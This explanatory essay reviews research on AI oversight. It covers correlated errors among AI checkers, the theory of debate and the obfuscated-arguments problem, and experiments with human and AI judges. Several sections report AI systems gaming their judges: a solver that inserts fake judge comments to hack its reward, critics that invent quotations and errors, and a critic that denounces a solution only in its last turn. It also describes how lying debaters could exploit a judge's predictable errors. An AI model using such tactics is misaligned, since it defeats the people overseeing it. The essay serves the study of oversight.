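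Rare failures are hard to rule out from a track record, even when they are easy to see. If a system fails disastrously in one of every 1,000 cases on average, there is a 37 percent chance that its first 1,000 cases include no disaster. It takes about 3,000 cases without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Developers also replace their models every few months, and the old model's record may not apply to the new one. A record on routine cases is also weak evidence of how a system will handle unusual ones, where people may most want the help of a more capable system.

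### A second opinion from another AI

A second opinion helps only when the second expert doesn't make the same mistake. Goldman observed that if a guru's followers repeat whatever he says, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his word, however many of them there are. AI models from different companies don't simply repeat one another, but they learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes.

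Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out what is at stake. If two checkers have false approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both approve is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If one checker approves 10 percent of false claims, another approves 5 percent, and their errors are independent, they will both approve 0.5 percent of false claims. If the weaker checker catches none of the better one's mistakes, they will both approve 5 percent, the same share as the better checker would approve alone.

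Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which erred on a test of Colombian law picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of those questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model.

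Different models also tend to make the same errors outside multiple-choice tests. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed the same 17 problems. A vote among the models could not have solved those 17, because no model had the right answer.

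*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. A panel of *k* judges with an average error correlation of *φ* is worth *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, so they were worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth less than 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02 percent of the time. Human panels were worth roughly twice as many votes.

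The tests themselves may cause some of these shared errors. Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small study of hard science questions, lists flawed questions, shared training data and common misconceptions as possible causes of shared wrong answers. But Kohli's nine judges were still worth only 2.0 votes on another task that had definite right answers, so ambiguity can't explain the whole pattern.

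Choosing a checker from a different model family, as is often advised, seems to help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues read the judgments of 15 models from their internal activity. In their main comparison, choosing a model from a different family lowered the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the judgments and rose slightly with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

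An overseer can't easily rely on a more accurate checker if the system under review is already the most capable one available. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they accepted errors they shared with those models. The judges underrated stronger models because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error. An overseer who relies on a weaker AI's second opinion may therefore see objections to the stronger system's best work.

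Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to each question, they share an error, and the overseer can tell this without being able to do the arithmetic. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes, the method exposed 30 to 78 percent of the shared errors in written answers. It can't expose a shared error if both models are consistently wrong, such as by answering that 61 is larger than 72 and not smaller.

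Instead of asking another model for a second opinion on an AI's work, a person could run the program on new data, repeat a measurement, or ask a specialist who reached a conclusion before seeing the AI's. Human specialists are often less accurate than the AI, but they may be less likely to repeat its mistakes. If only another AI can follow the work, its opinion will omit many of the errors the two systems share, which is one reason to have two systems argue opposite sides before a layperson.

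## Setting up a debate before a weaker judge

An AI that reviews another AI's work may share its mistakes, and it has no incentive to search hard for the ones it doesn't share. Debate creates that incentive by having two AI systems argue against each other, so that whatever one wins the other loses. The judge may be a person or a less capable model. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way when their work is too hard for people to assess directly. Barnes and Christiano, in a *Writeup* of later research on debate, connect the idea to the problem of relying on experts. A procedure that gets human experts to give helpful answers to people who can't check them might also work for AI.

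The proposal rests on the claim that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A liar has to defend every part of a false story that the opponent questions, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw in it. Irving and colleagues don't claim to have proved this for human judges, and they say that only experiments can show whether it holds for a particular kind of question.

In the simplest version, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one system says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because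 each side raises only the point it considers decisive. A short debate can therefore settle a question with a vast number of arguments on both sides. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't tell whether a master's move is good but can count the score after two masters have played the game out.

### A sum of 1,024 numbers

Adding up a long list of numbers shows how debate can work even when the judge could never do the whole task. One AI, the claimant, says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,300. The true sum is 51,200, and a second AI, the challenger, disputes the claim. The claimant must then state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks that the two sums add up to 51,300, and the challenger picks the half whose sum it believes is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half until a single number is left.

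| Round | Numbers in dispute | Claimed sum | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,024 | 51,300 | 51,200 |
| 1 | 512 | 25,650 | 25,550 |
| 2 | 256 | 12,900 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 1 | 147 | 47 |

After ten rounds, the judge looks up one number in the list, finds 47 where the claimant had said 147, and rules for the challenger. The claimant could have spread the error over both halves, but at least one half had to be wrong each time, because two correct halves can't add up to a wrong total. If the claimant had told the truth from the start, all its figures would have been right, and the challenger would have lost whichever halves it picked. The claimant's best strategy is therefore to state the true sum. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number, and a list of a million numbers would need only ten more rounds.

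Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below an enormous limit. The judge only has to add and subtract, then test whether one number is prime.

### What the theory promises

To see how far this could go, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a computer program limited to polynomial time, which means its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

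With a single claimant, such a judge can settle any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, like a finished sudoku. If two debaters play as well as possible, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and nearly all experts believe it also contains much harder problems.

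The difference comes from the opponent's replies. Let *H* be the judge and *q* the question. A single claimant wins if there is some statement *x* that the judge accepts, written *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. In a debate, the claimant needs an *x*₁ such that for every reply *y*₁ there is an *x*₂ such that for every reply *y*₂, and so on, the judge accepts at the end. When the number of exchanges can grow with the length of the question, statements of this form cover all of PSPACE, including whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. Nobody could read through every possible game, but two perfect players can settle the question by playing one.

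Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never miss a good move, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Neither debater can fake the evidence it shows, since it would be pointless to debate how a coin landed if nobody ever showed the coin. The debaters must also be about equally strong and must not cooperate. Finally, training has to produce something close to best play, and it might not. Two systems that have both become honest could lose the ability to expose lies, and then one could start lying again and win for a while.

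Debate also helps only judges who already have some minimum level of ability. Irving and Amanda Askell made this point in 2019, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. By calling it the first, the debater gives up the chance to switch to another lemma if this one holds up. The dispute may then narrow to a single inference that follows by plain logic, even though the judge doesn't know what half its words mean. It is uncertain whether people can reliably check such inferences.

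Many questions also don't split into parts as neatly as a sum does. Suppose five studies suggest that a drug is safe, but all five used the same flawed patient records. A debate that narrows to one study may reveal no error in how its researchers analyzed the records, and the judge may count the studies as five separate pieces of evidence. *automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that debate and similar methods may fail because they have no good way to combine correlated evidence like this.

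### When nobody can find the mistake

The challenger in the sum example had to know which half was wrong, and it could find out by adding up the numbers itself. Now suppose the numbers are the weights of 1,024 sealed crates on a truck. The challenger has weighed the loaded truck, so it knows that the claimed total is 100 kilograms too high, but it doesn't know what any single crate weighs. The judge has a scale that holds only one crate. Each time the claimant gives figures for two halves, the challenger can only guess which figure is wrong. If one crate accounts for the whole error, ten guesses will lead to that crate once in 1,024 debates. In the other 1,023, the judge weighs a different crate, finds that the claimant was right about it and accepts a false total.

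This is the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can turn a question that is easy for both debaters into many claims that are hard to check. The honest debater then knows that the argument contains a mistake but can't find it. The dishonest debater may not know where the mistake is either, for instance if it estimated the weights from photographs, in which case closer questioning wouldn't help. The judge can't simply accept the complaint that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest challenger could make the same complaint about a correct argument. Barnes reported in 2020 that the problem had arisen naturally in experiments.

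Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid it by making the claimant write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger points to a step, and the judge rules on that step alone. The honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing, not much more than solving the problem takes, and it wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays the same however long the argument is, so a person could help train an AI to draft contracts by reading a few sentences of each contract. Because human judgments vary, the method guarantees that the honest side wins more often than not, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result makes its victory more certain.

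This assumes that the claimant can write out its reasoning in full and that the challenger can go through all of it. In the truck example, the challenger would have to be able to weigh every crate. An AI that writes code would have to explain how and why each piece of the code works. Many correct answers may have no such explanation, or none that anyone could produce in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* reports that natural attempts to bring back the shortcut of splitting up the argument, as in the sum example, also bring back the obfuscated arguments.

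*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer method that keeps the shortcut but changes the challenger's task. The claimant breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the challenger gives each a probability of being true. The claimant must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither side can find a flaw, the challenger wins. Obfuscation therefore no longer helps the claimant, because a claimant that has hidden a mistake even from itself can't show that the challenger's doubts are unreasonable. An honest challenger can always find probabilities that the claimant can't tell from the true ones, using not much more computation than the claimant.

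A challenger can defeat some correct arguments by casting slight doubt on many steps. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps and fails if any one of them is wrong. If the challenger gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being right and treats errors as independent, the whole proof has only a 36 percent chance of being right. The claimant may be unable to show that 99.9 percent is too low for any particular step, so it can lose even though its proof is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest claimant only if its argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion. A programmer who backs up a claim with many overlapping tests has a stable argument, because some doubt about each test has little effect on the probability that the claim is true.

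An honest challenger wins on average against a dishonest claimant even when the argument is unstable, so the method's errors should mostly be rejections of true claims that have no stable argument. An overseer using it should rarely approve bad work but will reject some good work. Nobody knows how many important questions have a stable argument. Stability is also hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three researchers who joined later found and corrected the error.

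### How many judgments a debate needs

Human attention is expensive, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of a debate the judge must read. They describe a calculation as a circuit, a network of simple logic gates that each combine two bits, a bit being a single 0 or 1. The claimant writes down the output of every gate. The challenger points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which gate it is, then the gate's two inputs and its claimed output. For a circuit with *m* gates, this takes at most

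log₂ *m* + 3

bits. A calculation with a million gates needs about 23 bits, and one with a trillion gates needs about 43. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that every problem in PSPACE needs only a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the question's length. When the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least 20.

The judge uses most of these bits only to find where to look, then judges one small step, so a debate need not take much of a person's time. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't remove the obfuscated-arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few judgments are enough for debaters with limited power, and whether debates between real language models are close to this efficient.

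### When the judge errs predictably

If a verdict depends on a single judgment, an error in that judgment can make the verdict wrong. The theory mostly assumes this problem away. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), like earlier work, represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that returns a fixed answer to each question. Such a theory can guarantee at most that a debate reaches the verdict people would have reached by checking everything themselves, so the debate can reproduce a mistake they would all have made.

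A judge's small error rate can also lead to the wrong verdict in nearly every debate. Suppose the judge in the sum example misreads 1 percent of the numbers, always the same ones. If the debate ended at a random number, the judge would be wrong 1 percent of the time. But the judge misreads about ten of the 1,024 numbers, and a claimant who knows which ones can put its lie there. The honest challenger will lead the judge straight to the lie, and the judge will miss it. A dishonest challenger could likewise steer an honest claimant toward a true number that the judge misreads. Longer lists make this worse because they give a liar more places to look for a number the judge misreads.

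Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in a 2026 paper on judge hacking, as Carro and colleagues summarize it, that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win. They say that what matters is how well judges do on the claims a dishonest debater could steer them to, which average accuracy doesn't measure. They also argue that juries could help if the jurors don't share the same biases.

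Suppose each juror misreads 1 percent of the 1,024 numbers and the jurors' errors are independent. A single judge will almost certainly misread at least one number, which a lying debater can exploit. With a jury that decides by majority, the chance of misreading at least one number falls to 26 percent for three jurors and 1 percent for five. If all the jurors misread the same numbers, a jury of five is no more reliable than a single judge.

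People do share many errors. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as possible sources of systematic error in human supervision. Irving and colleagues worried most about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the opponent's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) adds that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as a flaw. Possible remedies include training judges, choosing people who show less of this bias, and leaving out the kinds of question they judge badly. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers changing the debate itself, such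 as when people are consulted, but expects such changes to solve only part of the problem. Debate's supporters treat good human input as a separate requirement, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that training explores enough possible behavior.

### Choices in running a debate

Whoever sets up a debate has to decide whether to assign the sides. Irving and colleagues want debaters to be free to choose what to argue for, and even to agree, so that training never requires anyone to defend a falsehood. For experiments they prefer to assign one side to lie, because if an honest debater can beat every liar, honesty is the best strategy. But an assigned liar may be a weak opponent. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), an earlier study by Carro's group, reports that AI systems argue more persuasively for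 what they already believe. A test with assigned sides may therefore make debate look safer than it would be against a system that has learned to lie well.

In the format that Elasky and colleagues use, one system proposes a solution and a critic decides whether to agree with it. Both can win, so the critic has no need to invent faults in good work. But two systems that can win together might settle on the same lie, a risk that Irving and colleagues foresaw when they considered rewarding both debaters for honesty. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make one side's gain the other's loss. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a system on an AI judge's verdicts. The judge gives eight verdicts on each solution. If a share *r* of them favor the solution, the system that proposed it receives *r* and the critic receives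 1 − *r*, so the critic gains whenever it persuades the judge to reject a correct answer.

When debaters take turns, the judge may also favor whoever speaks second, so Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time and showed each debate in both orders. Another option is to hold two debates, with each side going first once, but this doubles the judge's work. Simultaneous statements don't suit every debate because sometimes one side has to respond to the other. In the sum example, the challenger has to see the figures for both halves before it can pick one.

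The sum needed ten rounds because each round halved the dispute. Debates in ordinary language are usually much shorter. Carro and colleagues gave each side three turns, and Kenton and colleagues' simplest version has one solution and one critique, with an optional rebuttal. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after every statement. If each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end, either the debate was too short to settle anything or the judge can't follow it.

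Word limits keep judges attentive and also restrain the debaters. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements because they thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a person into doing something dangerous, so the opponent would have a chance to warn the judge before the manipulation succeeded. Kenton and colleagues needed limits because their AI judge was biased toward length. Without limits, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors properly.

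Judges who can ask questions may be able to clear up confusion that neither debater can see directly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the judge takes turns with the debaters and decides when to stop, but receives a penalty for a long debate. Questions also give a skilled debater more information about what the judge finds convincing. Elasky and colleagues left questions out after finding no significant effect on accuracy in early trials with one AI judge.

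### Consultancy as the comparison

A judge who does well after a debate might have done just as well after hearing one expert. Researchers therefore compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer to the judge. The sessions are often equally long, and in many versions the judge can ask questions. Consultancy resembles ordinary training on human approval, in which the judge also hears only one side. If judges do better after debate than after consultancy, the improvement is probably due to the opponent.

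The comparison can be unfair when researchers assign the consultant's answer, typically making it defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. Suppose an AI would get 90 percent of the questions right if it chose its own answers. A judge who always believed it would also be right 90 percent of the time, but only 50 percent of the time if the answers were assigned. A debate that left judges 75 percent accurate would look much better than assigned consultancy, even though the judges would have done better by trusting the AI's own answers. Elasky and colleagues therefore use open consultancy, where the AI argues for a solution it has produced itself.

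Open consultancy can be misleading in the opposite direction. If the AI in an experiment tries to be right, trusting it looks like a good policy, but oversight matters most when an AI argues for something it has reason to know is false. Assigning an AI a wrong answer to defend crudely imitates that case. An overseer who fears honest mistakes should compare debate with open consultancy, and one who fears deception should look at how often judges approve the assigned wrong answers. Debate also uses two AI systems while consultancy uses one, so some of debate's advantage could come from the extra computing. One way to check is to give the judge a second, independent consultant.

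## What experiments with weaker judges found

Debate has made weaker judges much more accurate in some experiments and less accurate in others. The results depend partly on what the judge lacked, since a judge who hasn't seen a document needs a different kind of help from one who can't follow the reasoning.

### Judges who could not see the text

*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, describes a reading test used in many early experiments. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and defend different answers to a question about it. The judge sees the debate but not the story, except for certified quotations that the debaters can show. A judge who guesses at random is right half the time.

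Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns between people did not make judges significantly more accurate. A year later, Michael and colleagues found that judges did better after debate than after consultancy when skilled people argued, but not when the language model GPT-4 did. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the judges' errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent could have quoted.

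In 2024 Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about the stories, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But in consultancy, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate. These results are some of the best evidence that persuasive skill does less harm when an equally skilled opponent can answer.

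But these judges lacked information that a debater could supply by quoting the right passage. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage themselves. An earlier study by Kenton's group, also from 2024, included math, code, logic and image questions with no hidden text. On these, debate gave smaller gains over consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

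### Judges who could see everything

In their 2026 experiments, Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge proposed solutions to 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. The judge saw the whole task and the proposed solution. A stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the researchers compared this setup with open consultancy.

Each score below is the average of the judge's success rates on right and wrong solutions. The last column shows how often the judge had worked through the solution itself when it reached a correct verdict after a debate.

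| Debater and judge | Task | Score, consultancy | Score, debate | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.77 | 0.91 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.77 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.69 | 0.83 | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.78 | 0.79 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.74 | 0.74 | 53% |

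Debate added 14 to 16 points over consultancy for three pairs of models and had no measurable effect for the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair halved to about 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy. In plain accuracy, the three gains were between 8 and 11 points.

Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three pairs that benefited, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which the program failed.

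Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Every debater in the study was better at checking solutions than at finding them, including the two whose criticism was useless, so that alone wasn't enough. The gpt-oss judge worked through the solution in 82 percent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in 31 percent after debate, when it tended to summarize the two sides instead of testing the claim.

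Even the judges that benefited may have judged less independently than these figures suggest. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's own, so an overseer could have done about as well by adopting the critic's verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes much of the judges' behavior as probably "rubber stamping". The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when the critic was wrong. Harder questions account for some of that drop, since critics err on them more often.

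Copying the critic works well if the critic gives its best answer, as these critics did. They could agree with the proposer and had not been trained to win. A commenter on the update objected that this setup is closer to giving a grader an assistant than to adversarial debate, which is what matters if one of the systems may be dishonest.

Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 percent of cases. Adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the code problems, so the critic contributed more than extra computing.

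The update also added math problems, on which debate beat consultancy for two of three pairs. One was the gpt-oss pair, whose judge scored 0.68 after consultancy and 0.75 after debate. But the same judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution and heard no arguments, so debate's advantage came entirely from the consultant's defense lowering the judge's score. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.64 with only the solution, 0.54 after consultancy and 0.69 after debate, so two-thirds of debate's advantage came from the same effect.

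### People who start with the wrong answer

People seem to benefit from debate more reliably than AI judges do, though the evidence is more limited than the headline figures suggest. In five experiments with a total of 507 people, Carro and colleagues asked members of the public about ten scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, such as supersonic aircraft and lab-grown embryo models. Each person chose between a true statement and a plausible false one, read an exchange in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued one side or both, and chose again.

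| Procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The 16-point rise with debate is statistically significant, but the two groups started at different levels of accuracy. The debate group began below the 50 percent expected from guessing and about 7 points below the average for all the human judges, while the consultancy group began slightly above 50 percent. The debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher than the consultancy group's, a difference that could easily arise by chance between two groups of about 100 people. Judges who had read a debate were still wrong more than 40 percent of the time.

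Weighting votes by confidence produced the best result. Carro and colleagues calculated this by combining the answers of people who had already judged debates, not by running a separate test. An ordinary majority vote improved accuracy by about as much as arithmetic predicts. If three independent judges are each right 58 percent of the time, their majority is right about 62 percent of the time. Weighting by confidence helped further because confident people were right more often. Judgments with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, though only 28 percent of judgments were that confident. Letting people discuss the debate with each other made no difference to their accuracy.

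Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied judgments about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. GPT-4o argued in both, using scientific sources, and the judges could ask questions. In the consultancies, GPT-4o defended an assigned answer, which was right about half the time.

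| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptics | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream and skeptical judges both gained about 7 points from debate, so the benefit was not limited to people who already leaned toward the scientific consensus. Among mainstream judges, debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy, but about half of that lead arose because consultancy made them do worse. Debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptics could be due to chance.

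These counts also give the false approval rate. People ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84 percent of sessions when it argued for the right answer and in 63 percent when it argued for the wrong one. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half gave up their answer. In debates, where one side always defended the wrong answer, people chose that answer 30 percent of the time, so debate has a large advantage on this measure.

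Debate also left people less overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.335 after consultancy and 0.231 after debate. Someone who always answered "50 percent" would score 0.25, so people did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

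Style still influences judges when an opponent argues back. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 369 people each read one debate about who was guilty in a detective story. Both sides argued from the same facts, but in most of the debates one side also used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. These tactics moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether it was right or wrong. Of the debates with these tactics, the experimenters kept only those that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, though it might be larger with a system trained to win.

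### AI judges in the same debates

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge their debates. The models already knew many of the facts, so most started far above the human judges and had less to gain. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance, and did no better with consultancy. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent, slightly worse than guessing.

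To imitate people with mistaken beliefs, the researchers instructed some judges to hold a true or false general view of the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false view were right 13 percent of the time before the debate and 8 percent after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges with a false view improved, but only from 4 to 20 percent. A model instructed to hold a belief may be following instructions when it resists the evidence, so these figures are weak evidence of how a sincerely mistaken judge would behave.

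Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent, mostly because two correct judges gave in to the one who was wrong. Discussion helped only in panels that mixed models and personas, where it raised the accuracy of seven judges from 58 to 64 percent.

Rahman and colleagues had better results with AI judges. Models that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs judged 78.5 percent of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debate, compared with 70.1 percent for people. The two studies used different models, topics and ways of inducing beliefs, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Anyone replacing human judges with cheaper AI ones would first need to test the particular AI judge.

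### Training systems to debate

In the experiments above, researchers used debate to help a judge reach a verdict. Training the debaters on those verdicts gives them time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

The first attempts again used stories hidden from the judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that judges became more accurate after debaters had practiced against copies of themselves, an improvement that earlier training had not produced.

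In 2026, Kenton and colleagues moved to hard math problems, with no hidden text. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model kept fixed during training. In the version without a critic, the model soon learned reward hacking, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. It began to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and by 60 percent of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 to 500 words.

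With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy also peaked slightly higher and then stayed near its peak.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key, no judge | 77.3% |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the right answers, (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), though the gain was only 2.1 percentage points. The stability is more valuable, because without an answer key developers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they can't stop training at the peak.

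The result depended on word limits that kept critics from winning by length, and on training the critic along with the solver. Preliminary versions with a fixed critic did no better than versions with no critic. Kenton and colleagues instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions but rewarded them for the solver's losses, and by late in training they rarely conceded anything, even under the word limits. The critics pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems.

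When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, critics learned to invent quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may have mattered here and not in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues because the untrained critics in those experiments seldom made false accusations to rebut.

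A separate test suggests that it can be hard to convince a weak judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned which solutions were correct, but it was slow to learn how to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's verdicts changed too erratically or too little for the critic to learn from them.

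In the 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, by contrast, the solutions to math problems improved, but the critic learned to exploit the judge by attacking solutions in harsh and unfounded terms, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree at first and then denounce the solution in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

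The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kenton and colleagues found that their own critics dominated before they imposed word limits, and they think that hacking the judge is the default outcome of training with debate. They also note that the model used by Wells and colleagues could already solve most of the problems it was given. When solutions contain few real mistakes, a critic has a stronger incentive to invent them. In both experiments the solver still had an incentive to be correct, because correct solutions were easier to defend. However, an overseer who used such a judge to approve finished work would reject a lot of good work.

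To imitate training with less compute, researchers at the group Arcadia Alignment had a model write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and selected the ones a weaker judge liked best. On programming problems, the more strongly they selected for the judge's approval, the worse the chosen solutions were. Adding a critic counteracted this judge hacking on two of the three sets of tasks. Also selecting the critic's most successful arguments made no measurable difference, which seems to conflict with the finding that a fixed critic was useless. But the selection was much milder than real training, in which a solver has thousands of chances to learn what a fixed critic misses, and 28 problems are too few to reveal a small effect.

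### Advisers who can change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* that debate fails weak judges because it never lets the experts resolve their disagreement. In their alternative, two experts start with different answers, at least one of them right. They look for the source of their disagreement, and each may adopt the other's answer. The judge then sees the exchange. On expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this method. With debate, they were right 49.2 percent of the time, about the same as choosing between the two answers at random.

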